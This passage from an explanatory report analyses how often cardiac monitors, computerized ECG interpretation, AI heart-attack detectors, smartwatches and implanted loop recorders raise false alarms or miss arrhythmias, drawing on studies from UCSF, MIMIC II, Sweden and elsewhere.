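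True alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm seem to have prompted no treatment. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* (Hu, 2019) reports that the UCSF laboratory later searched patients' charts for responses to these alarms and found none. A nurse may check on a patient without recording it, so the lack of charted responses doesn't prove that nobody responded.

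### How much depends on a few patients

The patient with bundle branch block and small QRS complexes in the limb leads produced 5,725 of the 12,671 judged alarms, or 45%. This one unusual case could in principle have created the whole result, so the result is worth recalculating without it.

If all 5,725 alarms were false, then 5,526 of the other patients' 6,946 alarms were also false, or 79.6%. If some of the 5,725 were true, the percentage of false alarms among the other patients was higher, so 79.6% is the minimum.

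The true figure for the other patients is probably close to 80%. *Patient characteristics associated with false arrhythmia alarms in intensive care*, a follow-up analysis of the same recordings, reports that the highest rate of false alarms in any patient was 7.7 an hour. Over the study's 744 hours, that rate would produce about 5,730 alarms, almost exactly the number from this patient. So this patient was probably in intensive care for the whole month, and nearly all of their alarms were probably false.

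The same analysis reports that the two patients with the most alarms produced 6,940 between them. If all of those were false, the share for everyone else was still at least 75%. (The analysis counts 11,345 false alarms in total, or 89.5%, slightly more than the original paper. The difference is too small to matter here.)

Kaski and colleagues excluded far more. If the 24 patients they left out produced 81.3% of the original false alarms, as they did in GE's rerun, the other 437 patients had about 2,100 false alarms. Even if all the true alarms came from those 437 patients, about 60% of their alarms were false.

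The 60% figure is not a better estimate of how often alarms are false in an intensive care unit, because it excludes patients with pacemakers or bundle branch block. These patients are routinely treated there, and a nurse assigned to one of them will hear false alarms all shift. The figure does show that most alarms were false even among patients without these problems. The percentages for individual alarm types are less reliable, since one patient may account for most of the alarms in some rows of the table.

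Counting patients instead of alarms avoids the problem, because a patient with thousands of alarms then counts only once. *Double Trouble Patients With Both True and False*, another analysis of the UCSF data, divides the 461 patients like this:

| Arrhythmia alarms during the stay | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211 | 46% |
| Only false | 167 | 36% |
| Both true and false | 71 | 15% |
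| Only true | 12 | 3% |

Of the 250 patients with any of these alarms, two-thirds had only false ones. Most of the 83 patients who had a true alarm also had false ones, so a nurse could rarely conclude that a particular patient's monitor was reliable. The nurse also could not safely assume that a patient with many false alarms would never have a true one.

### Which patients set off the most false alarms

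The study of patient characteristics found more false alarms in several groups:

- patients aged 60 or over
- confused patients
- patients with heart or lung disease
- patients on mechanical ventilation
- patients with bundle branch block or a paced ventricular rhythm

The researchers used statistical tests that limit the influence of extreme cases, so the patient with 5,725 alarms does not explain these differences.

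Confused patients may have more false alarms because they move restlessly, and patients with bundle branch block or pacing may have more because the software has difficulty with wide beats. The link with mechanical ventilation is harder to explain. Ventilated patients may simply be sicker, and also more likely to be confused or have heart disease. The comparisons seem to have examined one characteristic at a time, so they can't show which ones matter independently.

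Patients with both true and false alarms spent an average of 208 hours in intensive care, compared with 106 hours for those with only false alarms. A longer stay allows more time for both software errors and real arrhythmias, which could by itself put many long-stay patients in the group with both kinds of alarm.

### Events that raised no alarm

Although the UCSF study could not measure sensitivity, Drew and colleagues are confident that the monitors missed no lethal event. Seventeen patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and several arrhythmia and limit alarms came before each arrest.

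This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, at an average of 53 alarms per patient per hour, some alarms would come before almost any moment. The 17 cases show that the monitors sounded alarms before an arrest, but not that the software identified the right rhythm or detected arrhythmias that ended before the patient collapsed.

The only available estimate of missed events is rough. In *Reducing False Alarm Rates for Critical Arrhythmias Using the Arterial Blood Pressure*, Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues studied 3,084 true alarms from another hospital and estimated that another 200 to 300 events had probably gone undetected. They based this on earlier work, including a test of GE software that found a sensitivity of 94%. At that sensitivity, 3,084 detected events would imply about 197 missed ones. But the test covered only 151 alarms, and nobody had searched the hospital's recordings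 for missed events.

### Results from other hospitals

Aboukhalil and colleagues (2008) studied alarms in the MIMIC II database from Philips monitors in 48 intensive care beds at one hospital. They considered only red alarms, the most urgent kind, in patients with a pressure sensor in an artery. Two members of an eleven-person group judged each alarm independently. The group included a physician, signal-processing experts and graduate students.

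The judges disagreed, or at least one of them was unsure, on 2,234 of the first 8,636 alarms (26%), and a senior reviewer then decided. The researchers removed some alarms, including repeats for the same event, which left 5,386 alarms from 447 patients. Of these alarms, 42.7% were false. The database's curators published the judgments so that other researchers could test software on them (PhysioNet, *Annotated alarms*, 2011).

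At the third hospital, Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn, Parita Soni and colleagues looked back at 2,408 alarms from 350 intensive care patients over a year to check whether each reported event had happened. Health Data Management's *Brooklyn hospital's ICU plagued by false cardiac monitor alarms* (2017) reports that 77% of the alarms were false and gives figures for each type. According to Medical Xpress' *You rang?* (2017), the team presented the work as a poster at a chest physicians' conference. The next table compares the three hospitals.

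| False alarm share | UCSF | MIMIC II | Maimonides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | 67.0% | 90.7% | about 90% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 32.3% | 79.6% | 89.9% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 86.8% | 46.6% | 96.5% |
| Slow heart rate | not judged | 29.3% | 80.6% |
| Fast heart rate | not judged | 23.1% | 15.6% |
| All alarms judged | 88.8% | 42.7% | 77% |

The overall false alarm share for MIMIC II is low partly because nearly half of its alarms were for a very fast or very slow heart rate, and most of those were true. If we count only asystole, ventricular tachycardia and ventricular fibrillation, the false alarm share is 59% for MIMIC II and 82% for UCSF. This gap is still large, but only about half the size of the gap between the overall shares.

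Differences between the patients probably explain some of the remaining gap, since the MIMIC II patients whose alarms were judged likely moved less than the average UCSF patient. Aboukhalil and colleagues also expect more false alarms among the 36% of MIMIC II patients who never had an arterial pressure sensor. They removed repeated alarms, so one long-lasting fault could not count hundreds of times, as it could at UCSF.

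The MIMIC II hospital did worse on asystole. Its staff had set the monitors to analyse a single lead, although the software could use more, so a small QRS complex in that lead could cause a false alarm. Aboukhalil and colleagues attribute most of the false asystole alarms to complexes below the US standard's minimum of 0.15 mV. The UCSF researchers thought that software using all the leads could have found most of the beats missed there. Both accounts may be correct, since a complex that is tiny in one lead can be large in another.

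At Maimonides, the head of the medical intensive care unit blamed many of the false asystole alarms on electrodes falling off, especially in sweaty patients. Loose electrodes can't have been the usual cause at UCSF, where a heartbeat was visible in at least one lead during 91% of false asystole alarms. Changing electrodes more often might help some hospitals much more than others. Maimonides was already following its standard protocol for reducing false alarms when it recorded the 77%.

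The three studies' results are most similar for asystole, where at least two-thirds of the alarms were false, and for fast heart rates, where most were true at both hospitals that checked. The results differ most for ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia. The UCSF false-alarm rate for ventricular fibrillation comes from only 19 patients, so a few people with repeated true episodes could have lowered it greatly.

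### Do the figures apply to current monitors?

Recent papers often quote high shares of false alarms that they did not measure. *A new algorithm for an old problem* (Harvey, 2023) cites 2017 practice standards for the claim that 68% to 99% of alarms are false or nonactionable. That range includes correct alarms that needed no response, so it is not the share of alarms that were false. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight*, a 2026 paper on portable ECG recorders, cites earlier studies in which 85% to 99% of arrhythmia alerts in intensive care were false. The overall figures from MIMIC II and Maimonides are both below that range.

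Medical Xpress' *Most ICU patient alarms not clinically accurate or relevant* (2018) describes a review of alarm studies that concluded, more cautiously, that more than half of arrhythmia alarms in recent studies were inaccurate. The reviewers also warned that researchers often include inaccurate alarms when they count clinically irrelevant ones, which makes the two problems hard to separate.

The UCSF figure was already partly out of date when it was published. In their rerun, Kaski and colleagues found that GE's newer software gave 18% to 66% fewer false alarms than the old software, depending on how the old software was set, with no loss of true events.

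Even the larger improvement would leave most alarms false. If it applied to every UCSF patient, the 11,251 false alarms would fall to about 3,800 while the 1,405 true ones stayed the same, so 73% of alarms would still be false. With the smaller improvement, 87% would be false. Hu, who worked on the original UCSF study, wrote in 2019 that the core software of the monitors at his hospital had barely changed in decades. The GE results suggest that newer software can do better, but a hospital would have to check a sample of its own alarms to know what share of them are false on its current monitors.

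## How often is the computer's reading of a standard ECG wrong?

The software in an ECG machine usually recognises a normal rhythm but makes many more mistakes when the rhythm is abnormal. In *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm* (2007), Shah and Rubin compared the software's readings of 2,112 randomly selected 12-lead ECGs with those of two experts.

| True rhythm | ECGs | Read correctly | Accuracy |
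|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm | 1,753 | 1,666 | 95.0% |
| Any other rhythm | 359 | 192 | 53.5% |
| All | 2,112 | 1,858 | 88.0% |

### Why the average looks so good

The overall accuracy of 88% is close to the figure for sinus rhythm because 83% of the ECGs showed sinus rhythm. A machine that printed "sinus rhythm" on every ECG would have been right 83% of the time.

The average also depends on how many patients have sinus rhythm. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, the software would be right about 94% of the time at a health check where 98% of people have sinus rhythm, but only 74% of the time on a ward where half do.

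A doctor doesn't know the true rhythm in advance, so how often each printed diagnosis is right is more useful to know. In this sample, "sinus rhythm" was right 93% of the time and any other printed rhythm only 59% of the time. The published figures imply that the software labelled about 121 of the 359 abnormal rhythms as sinus rhythm and mistook another 46 for a different abnormal rhythm. The first error may be more dangerous, because a printout that reads "sinus rhythm" gives the doctor no reason to look again.

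Patients with pacemakers can account for many of the errors. NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital (2005) reported that its cardiologists had to revise 13.2% of the computer's rhythm statements on 4,297 consecutive ECGs. The 343 patients with pacemakers were 8% of the sample but accounted for nearly half of the errors, mostly because the software did not recognise the small, brief signals of modern pacemakers. Without these patients, the revision rate was 7.8%. The software called 10% of the abnormal rhythms normal, compared with about a third in Shah and Rubin's sample.

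Among mostly healthy people, errors are rarer still. Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021), in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, reviewed 50,000 consecutive ECGs from medical check-ups in Japan and judged 1,108 (2.2%) of the computer diagnoses inappropriate. This count covers all diagnoses, not just rhythm. The lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean the software is better than the American programs, since most of the people tested had little wrong with them.

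### False diagnoses of atrial fibrillation

Researchers have paid particular attention to atrial fibrillation because a false diagnosis can lead to years of unnecessary treatment. Blood can clot in the quivering atria and cause a stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting but can cause serious bleeding.

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that the software had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 of the ECGs (19%), which came from 382 of the patients (35%). The share of patients is higher because those who really had atrial fibrillation tended to have more ECGs in the collection. It is also the better guide to how many people a false diagnosis could harm.

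In *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2012), Bae, Lee and colleagues had two cardiologists reread all 10,279 ECGs in their sample. The software identified atrial fibrillation correctly on 840 ECGs, reported it falsely on 98 and missed it on 119.

These counts give a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 99%, but about 10% of the software's diagnoses of atrial fibrillation (98 of 938) were false, because most of the ECGs did not show the arrhythmia. False diagnoses were more likely when the heart rate was 60 or below or the baseline was noisy. The software was more likely to miss atrial fibrillation when the heart rate was high or the electrical activity of the atria was faint.

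In the third study, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) searched six months of ECGs from all 31 primary health care centres in one Swedish region. The University of Glasgow's software had diagnosed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter in 988 patients. Two experienced readers checked one ECG per patient, and a third reviewed the apparent errors. They concluded that 89 of the 988 diagnoses (9%) were wrong.

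The table compares the three studies. The Swedish figures include atrial flutter.

| | Bogun and colleagues | Bae and colleagues | Lindow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer diagnoses checked | 2,298 | 938 | 988 |
| False diagnoses | 442 (19%) | 98 (10%) | 89 (9%) |
| Errors left uncorrected | 92 of 382 patients (24%) | 17 of 217 ECGs, including missed cases (8%) | 36 of 77 patients with a doctor's reading on file (47%) |
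| Treatment consequences | 39 patients wrongly treated | Some inappropriate tests or treatment, no serious harm | 12 patients wrongly given anticoagulants |

The doctors in Sweden corrected the fewest errors. They were general practitioners, while the other two studies took place in hospitals. But the researchers counted corrections differently, so the three rates are hard to compare closely.

### Why flutter is harder than fibrillation

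In atrial flutter, the atria beat regularly but fast, at 200 to 340 beats a minute by the Swedish study's definition. The ECG shows a continuous series of waves instead of separate P waves. Doctors prescribe anticoagulants for atrial flutter, as they do for atrial fibrillation.

The Swedish software was wrong in 27 of 80 diagnoses of flutter (34%), compared with 62 of 908 diagnoses of fibrillation (7%). More than half of the patients falsely diagnosed with fibrillation had sinus rhythm with premature atrial beats. Of those falsely diagnosed with flutter, 12 had ordinary sinus rhythm and nine had another fast rhythm from above the ventricles.

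Artifact can also look like flutter waves. In one recording, the software mistook artifact from the patient's moving left leg for flutter, although lead I was clean.

A doctor has more reason to doubt a printout that reads "atrial flutter" than one that reads "atrial fibrillation", but flutter is much rarer, so false diagnoses of fibrillation still outnumbered those of flutter by more than two to one.

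### From printout to prescription

Suppose a 78-year-old who feels well has an ECG during a routine blood pressure check at a health centre. A few premature atrial beats make the rhythm irregular, and the software misses the small P waves and prints "atrial fibrillation". The irregular rhythm seems to confirm the printout, so the doctor prescribes an anticoagulant to prevent a stroke.

About half of the misdiagnosed Swedish patients had come for a routine visit like this one, and only 3% had come because of palpitations. Lindow and colleagues found the doctor's own reading in the medical records of 77 patients. The doctor had corrected the mistake in 41 cases and accepted it in 36. Twelve patients then started anticoagulants they did not need. Others were sent for tests or to hospital, including ten to an emergency department, and one was referred for cardioversion, a procedure to restore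 a normal rhythm. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time.

The error sometimes persisted. Five of the 12 patients on anticoagulants later received a correct diagnosis, at a follow-up visit or from the regional anticoagulation service, but the researchers do not report a correction for the other seven. In the study by Bogun and colleagues, 43 patients received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes. This diagnosis is hard to disprove because doctors expect a normal ECG between episodes.

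These studies measured unnecessary drugs, tests and referrals, but did not show that the drugs injured anyone. Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding in the records of the 12 patients, and Bae and colleagues reported no serious consequences.

But 12 patients are far too few to show that the treatment was safe. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year on anticoagulants. At that rate, if all 12 had taken the drugs for a year, we would expect only 0.3 to 0.5 major bleeds, and the chance of seeing none would have been 60% to 70%.

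Missed atrial fibrillation could do more harm, since the patient may go without treatment to prevent a stroke. Katoh and colleagues describe a 71-year-old man whose ECG clearly showed atrial fibrillation. The software reported a slight conduction delay and sinus arrhythmia, and the check-up service told him to come back in a year. They also mention several patients who went untreated for many years because the software had reported a normal rhythm, but do not say whether any of them had a stroke.

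### Error counts since 2025

The highest recent error rate comes from a Polish study of 526 adults with cardiovascular complaints. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, found that one manufacturer's machine misread about 39% of the ECGs. The rate was 46% for people aged 60 or over and 32% for younger people. Specially trained medical students read each ECG first, and two cardiologists then checked the students' readings without seeing the computer's.

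Kraik and colleagues counted errors of every kind, including conduction problems, enlarged heart chambers and signs of ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle), so their result does not mean that software has become worse since 2007. The machine reported a false rhythm disturbance on 41 ECGs and missed a real one on 33. Rhythm errors therefore affected at most 74 ECGs, or 14% of the sample, which is close to Shah and Rubin's 12%.

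The paper gives the number of misread ECGs as 208 in one place and 193 in another, and the share with a falsely reported arrhythmia as both 28% and 21.2%. The 21.2% figure matches the counts. According to the discussion section, the machine also falsely reported ischaemia in 16% of patients, but this is 31 of the 193 misread ECGs, or about 6% of all 526 patients. The machine missed ischaemia in another 43 patients, or 8%.

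A much larger American study, *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025), compared 159,630 reports from GE's software with the versions that doctors signed at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The doctors had changed 31.3% of them.

Any difference in the text counted as a change, so some edits may have altered only the wording, but others clearly concerned the diagnosis. Doctors deleted "anterior infarct" (damage to the front of the heart from a heart attack) from 44.6% of the reports that contained it. They deleted "inferior infarct" from 32.0% of the reports that contained that term. False heart attack diagnoses were also the most common error in the Japanese check-ups, at 29.3% of the total. Pacemakers remained a problem, and doctors added "electronic ventricular pacemaker" to 1,826 reports that had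 not mentioned one.

The share of reports that doctors changed fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, as the hospital adopted newer versions of the software. Better software probably explains part of this, but the rate first rose to 47.6% in 2015–16. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience also changed fewer reports than those with 16 to 23 years. If less experienced doctors read more of the recent ECGs, the rate could have fallen even if the software had not improved.

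### Missed and false heart attacks

In many severe heart attacks, a clot blocks one of the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle with blood. This often raises the ST segment, the part of the ECG between the QRS complex and the T wave. Doctors call a heart attack with this pattern an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), and a hospital that recognises one calls in a team to reopen the artery through a catheter.

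Some blocked arteries raise the ST segment too little to meet the standard criteria, and some healthy people always have a raised ST segment. Katoh and colleagues show the ECG of a healthy 37-year-old man without symptoms, on which the software had printed "acute myocardial infarction" at his employment check-up.

Several recent studies test neural networks designed to detect a blocked artery from other features of the ECG as well as the raised ST segment. Most test Queen of Hearts, a network from the Slovak company Powerful Medical. The most direct comparison with conventional software is *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, from 2026. It covers 24,511 patients who came to Swedish emergency departments with chest pain in 2017 and 2018; 467 of them had a heart attack from a blocked artery.

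| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Heart attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 52% | 99% | about 220 | about 230 |
| Glasgow software | 32% | 98% | about 320 | about 360 to 600 |
| Standard STEMI criteria | 23% | 98% | about 360 | about 520 |

The last two columns are calculations from the published percentages. The network raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the STEMI criteria.

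It still missed nearly half of the heart attacks. The researchers had left out patients whom ambulances took straight to a coronary care unit, and these probably included many of the most obvious cases. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* describes an international evaluation in which a network detected about 81% of blocked arteries, compared with about 33% for the STEMI criteria.

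Other studies include only patients for whom a hospital had already called in the catheter team. According to the American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025), three American centres called in the team for 1,032 patients, 431 of whom did not have a STEMI. On the first ECG, Queen of Hearts identified 553 of the 601 real cases, while the hospitals' usual assessment identified 427.

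The size of the reduction in false alarms is less clear. The College gives a false positive rate of 7.9% for the network and 41.8% for the usual assessment. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a later review, gives the network's specificity in the same study as 81%, which would mean a false positive rate of 19% on the usual definitions. The network did better than the usual assessment on either figure, but only in patients who had already worried a doctor or paramedic. Robert Herman, who led the study, also has a commercial interest, since another paper on the network lists him as working at Powerful Medical.

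*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* (Karim, Helseth and colleagues, 2025) examines 42 patients with a proven coronary blockage and at least one ECG that conventional software had called normal. Queen of Hearts, an AI model, recognised the heart attack on the first ECG in 34 of them. The study shows that a "normal" printout can accompany a blocked artery. It can't show how often that happens, because the researchers selected cases that conventional software had misread and an expert had recognised. It also can't measure false alarms, because every patient had a heart attack.

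### Fewer false alarms or fewer missed heart attacks

A hospital that used an AI model to cancel unnecessary calls to the catheter team would also cancel some necessary ones. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* describes 304 emergency calls at one hospital, of which 118 were false. The model correctly rejected 86 of the false calls, but its sensitivity of 89.2% means that it would also have rejected about 20 of the 186 real cases.

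The balance between correct negative results and missed heart attacks was worse in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, which covers 2,523 patients. Only 133 of them had no heart attack, and the network gave a correct negative result for about 106 of these. But it also gave a negative result for about 129 of the 2,076 patients whose heart attack had an identifiable culprit artery. Some of those arteries had good blood flow again by the time doctors examined them, so not all of these errors would have delayed urgent treatment. Still, the network's sensitivity of 93.8% was too low for cancelling calls based on its result alone to be a clear benefit.

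In live use, an AI system may detect more heart attacks than doctors do but also raise more false alarms. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* reports on 1,524 patients in Busan, South Korea, in 2024. The AI system detected 96.7% of STEMIs, while doctors working alone detected 68.3%. But the system's specificity was 75.9%, compared with 84.5% for the doctors. At those rates, out of every 1,000 patients without a STEMI, the system would wrongly flag about 241 and the doctors about 155.

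Some of the apparent advantage of neural networks comes from where developers set the threshold for calling an ECG abnormal. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, a network correctly classified 83% of ECGs as normal or abnormal, compared with 57% for conventional software. But the conventional software was set to miss very little, and its sensitivity was 95%, compared with the network's 79%. When the researchers lowered the network's threshold to reach 95% sensitivity, its accuracy fell to 52%. The Swedish heart attack results are more convincing evidence for neural networks, because the network had higher sensitivity and slightly higher specificity than the conventional software.

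These comparisons provide little information about atrial fibrillation. In 2019, Smith, an emergency physician who also worked on the study of "normal" ECGs, published a direct comparison in which an early neural network diagnosed atrial fibrillation more accurately than both a conventional program called Veritas and doctors who had reviewed that program's output. To learn how many of its patients would avoid a needless anticoagulant prescription, a hospital would have to follow them from the computer's reading to any prescription, as the Swedish researchers did.

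## How do wearable, portable and implanted heart monitors fail?

Heart monitors used outside the hospital collect less information than bedside monitors, and many of their users are healthier than hospital patients. Both differences make false alerts more common. These devices also depend on a long chain of transmitters, servers and reviewers, so a correct alert can get lost before it reaches a doctor.

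A smartwatch checks the pulse by shining light into the skin and measuring how much comes back, which changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the wrist. This method, photoplethysmography (PPG), shows when each pulse arrives but not the P waves or QRS complexes. Many watches can also record a one-lead ECG, but the wearer has to start it.

An implanted loop recorder records the ECG continuously. It is about a third the size of an AAA battery, and a doctor inserts it under the skin of the chest, where it can stay for up to three years. Its electrodes are only a few centimetres apart and record a single lead, so reviewers cannot recognise a false alarm by finding a clean lead among several, as the UCSF researchers often did with seven.

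The wearer is also walking, working or sleeping, with no nurse nearby to see whether they look ill. Someone usually reviews the recording hours later or the next day.

### Why healthier users get more false alerts

*Wearables and Atrial Fibrillation*, a review, describes a neural network that detected atrial fibrillation from Apple Watch data. In patients who had come to hospital for cardioversion, its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 90.2%. Both figures fell to about 68% in outpatients, whose results the review treats as closer to everyday use. Some of the drop may come from unreliable labels, because the outpatients had reported their own atrial fibrillation.

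The next table applies these figures to 1,000 people in different populations. The first three rows use the same detector and differ only in how many people have atrial fibrillation.

| People with atrial fibrillation | Sensitivity and specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% and 90.2% | 490 | 49 | 91% |
| 100 | 98% and 90.2% | 98 | 88 | 53% |
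| 10 | 98% and 90.2% | 10 | 97 | 9% |
| 10 | 67.7% and 67.6% | 7 | 321 | 2% |

The fourth row uses the lower accuracy measured in outpatients.

### Smartwatch notifications

Watch manufacturers reduce false alerts by requiring repeated evidence. Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* that the Apple Watch software in Apple's first large study analysed one minute of pulse every two hours. If the pulse was irregular, the software checked every 15 minutes and notified the wearer when five out of six samples were irregular. *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* reports that Fitbit's software required at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm.

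Three large studies tested such notifications on people who already owned a device.

| Study | Participants | Typical age | Share notified | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Heart Study | 419,297 | 41 | 0.5% | ECG patch for 7 days |
| Fitbit Heart Study | 455,699 | 47 | 1.0% | ECG patch for 7 days |
| Huawei Heart Study | 187,912 | 35 | 0.23% | Consultation, resting ECG and 24-hour ECG |

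The Apple study, *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019), produced two very different accuracy figures. Of the 2,161 people notified, 450 returned a patch with usable data, and 34% of those patches showed atrial fibrillation. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* also gives a positive predictive value of 84% for notifications that arrived while the person was wearing the patch.

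A Canadian Medical Association summary for doctors takes 34% as the positive predictive value and concludes that the app caused many false alarms. That is probably too harsh, because people put on the patch an average of 13 days after the notification, according to the study abstract quoted by WRAL TechWire. Intermittent atrial fibrillation could easily have been absent during the week they wore it.

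The 84% figure is probably too high for a first notification, because it covers only people whose watch notified them again during the patch week. They are likely to have had more frequent atrial fibrillation than the rest. The true value is therefore probably between 34% and 84%. Neither figure covers the four in five notified people who returned no usable patch.

Even if every notification that the patch did not confirm was false, only about 0.34% of participants received a false notification over a typical four months of wear, although two-thirds of the notifications would be false.

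Patches showed atrial fibrillation in 35% of notified people aged 65 or over, almost the same as the overall 34%. A higher figure would be expected because atrial fibrillation is more common in older people, but they also have more premature beats, which may explain the small difference. The 35% estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 27% to 43%.

### What the watches miss

None of the three studies measured sensitivity in all participants, since almost nobody without a notification received an ECG patch. Johnson and colleagues report that in the Fitbit study, only 67.6% of the participants whose patch showed atrial fibrillation received a notification while it was happening. All of them had already had at least one notification before wearing the patch, so the watch might do worse in people with shorter episodes.

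The sampling schedule explains some of the misses. Johnson and colleagues calculate that a single episode had to last about 75 minutes to trigger the Apple notification. A 40-minute episode could fall entirely between two routine checks. The watch also usually stops sampling when the wearer moves or the strap is loose.

Johnson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which pulse-based watches had a pooled sensitivity of 97%, but they consider the sensitivity in daily use unknown. Even a watch that reads good signals accurately can miss episodes that occur when it isn't sampling.

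The Find-AF 2 Watch trial compared smartwatches with the implanted monitors that stroke patients already had. Uhe (2026) reports in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* that detection depended largely on how long the episode lasted and how long the patient wore the watch. Patients who charged their watch less often wore it longer and had more of their episodes detected. The Apple Watch and a PulseOn device did not differ significantly. Uhe gives no percentages for sensitivity, and the trial was small, with 60 patients assigned to either device.

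Neither a notification nor the absence of one therefore establishes whether a person has atrial fibrillation. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, a review, notes that European and American guidelines require an ECG for the diagnosis and that doctors should not prescribe anticoagulants on the basis of a notification alone.

### Recent results in older people

Watches may be more useful for people at high risk of stroke. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports the EQUAL trial, which randomly assigned 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or over to six months with a watch or to standard care. Doctors diagnosed new atrial fibrillation in 21 of the 219 patients with a watch (9.6%) and 5 of the 218 without one (2.3%).

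These patients recorded a 30-second ECG when they had symptoms or received a notification. Two cardiac nurses reviewed the recordings within 24 hours and discussed suspected arrhythmias with a cardiologist. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that 37 patients had at least one watch ECG initially labelled as atrial fibrillation, and that doctors confirmed the diagnosis in 20 (54%).

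The other 17 patients are about 8% of everyone who wore a watch, compared with 0.34% in the Apple Heart Study, but the two figures measure different things. The EQUAL patients sent in a median of 21 ECGs each, and each recording could be falsely labelled. Review by nurses and a cardiologist kept these false labels from becoming diagnoses.

Apple lent the watches for the trial. All the patients with a diagnosis started anticoagulants, but the trial was too small to show whether this prevented strokes. Uhe also cautions that nobody has yet shown that more intensive rhythm monitoring after a stroke prevents further strokes.

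Johnson and colleagues estimate that following up every notified wearer in the world with a week-long patch would generate 31 million days of ECG. They expect this to confirm 3.5 million cases of atrial fibrillation, but the number would be about 1.5 million if only a third of patches were positive, as in the Apple and Fitbit studies. They argue that the monitoring might do more good for patients who have had a stroke, many of whom get less than the recommended 72 hours.

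### False alerts from implanted loop recorders

Doctors implant loop recorders mainly to follow known atrial fibrillation, to look for it after an unexplained stroke, or to find the cause of fainting. *Incidence of false-positive transmissions during remote rhythm monitoring with implantable loop recorders* (2020) covers all 695 transmissions that 559 patients' recorders sent to one clinic over four weeks. A specialist nurse and a heart rhythm specialist judged each one. Every patient had a Medtronic Reveal LINQ with the standard detection settings.

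| Reason for the recorder | Patients | Transmissions that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Known atrial fibrillation | 321 | 46% |
| Fainting | 70 | 71% |
| Unexplained stroke | 168 | 86% |

This is the pattern that base rates predict, since most of the stroke patients had few or no real episodes to find.

The causes resemble those in hospital monitors. *Programming Optimization in Implantable Cardiac Monitors to Reduce False-Positive Arrhythmia Alerts* gives the standard rules of another recorder, Biotronik's BIOMONITOR III. The recorder reports atrial fibrillation when the intervals between heartbeats vary by more than 12.5% for six minutes, and asystole after a pause of more than three seconds.

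Undersensing, in which the recorder fails to detect real heartbeats, can cause false reports of both atrial fibrillation and asystole. At 75 beats a minute, the beats are 0.8 seconds apart. If the recorder misses one beat, it measures an interval of 1.6 seconds, and a series of missed beats can look like atrial fibrillation. If it misses three in a row, it measures an interval of 3.2 seconds and reports asystole.

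In the 2020 study, undersensing and loss of the signal were the main causes of false reports in scheduled transmissions. Premature beats were the main cause in alerts, at 52% according to *High Specificity Wearable Device With Photoplethysmography and Six-Lead Electrocardiography*. P waves are often too small in an implanted recorder's signal to help correct this mistake. According to *Preliminary results from the LUX‐Dx insertable cardiac monitor remote programming and performance*, older software that relied on irregular timing also could not detect atrial flutter effectively, because the heartbeats in flutter can be regular.

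The share of false alarms also depends heavily on whether researchers count alarms sent after diagnosis. *Clinical practice of continuous rhythm monitoring after embolic stroke of undetermined source* followed 172 stroke patients for a median of more than three and a half years. Their recorders sent 17,742 atrial fibrillation alarms, of which 1,121 (6.3%) were false. But 16,573 of the alarms came after doctors had diagnosed the patient with atrial fibrillation. Of the other 1,169 alarms, 48 were true and 1,121 (96%) were false.

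The higher percentage is more relevant to a doctor who is still looking for atrial fibrillation, but the counting method pushes it up. A patient's first confirmed alarm leads to a diagnosis, and later alarms count toward the other group, so each patient can contribute at most one true alarm but any number of false ones.

### What neural-network filters changed

Manufacturers have added neural networks that check recordings on a server before clinicians see them. Medtronic's AccuRhythm hides atrial fibrillation and pause episodes that it classifies as false. Biotronik's SmartECG only labels doubtful episodes, so the clinician still sees them.

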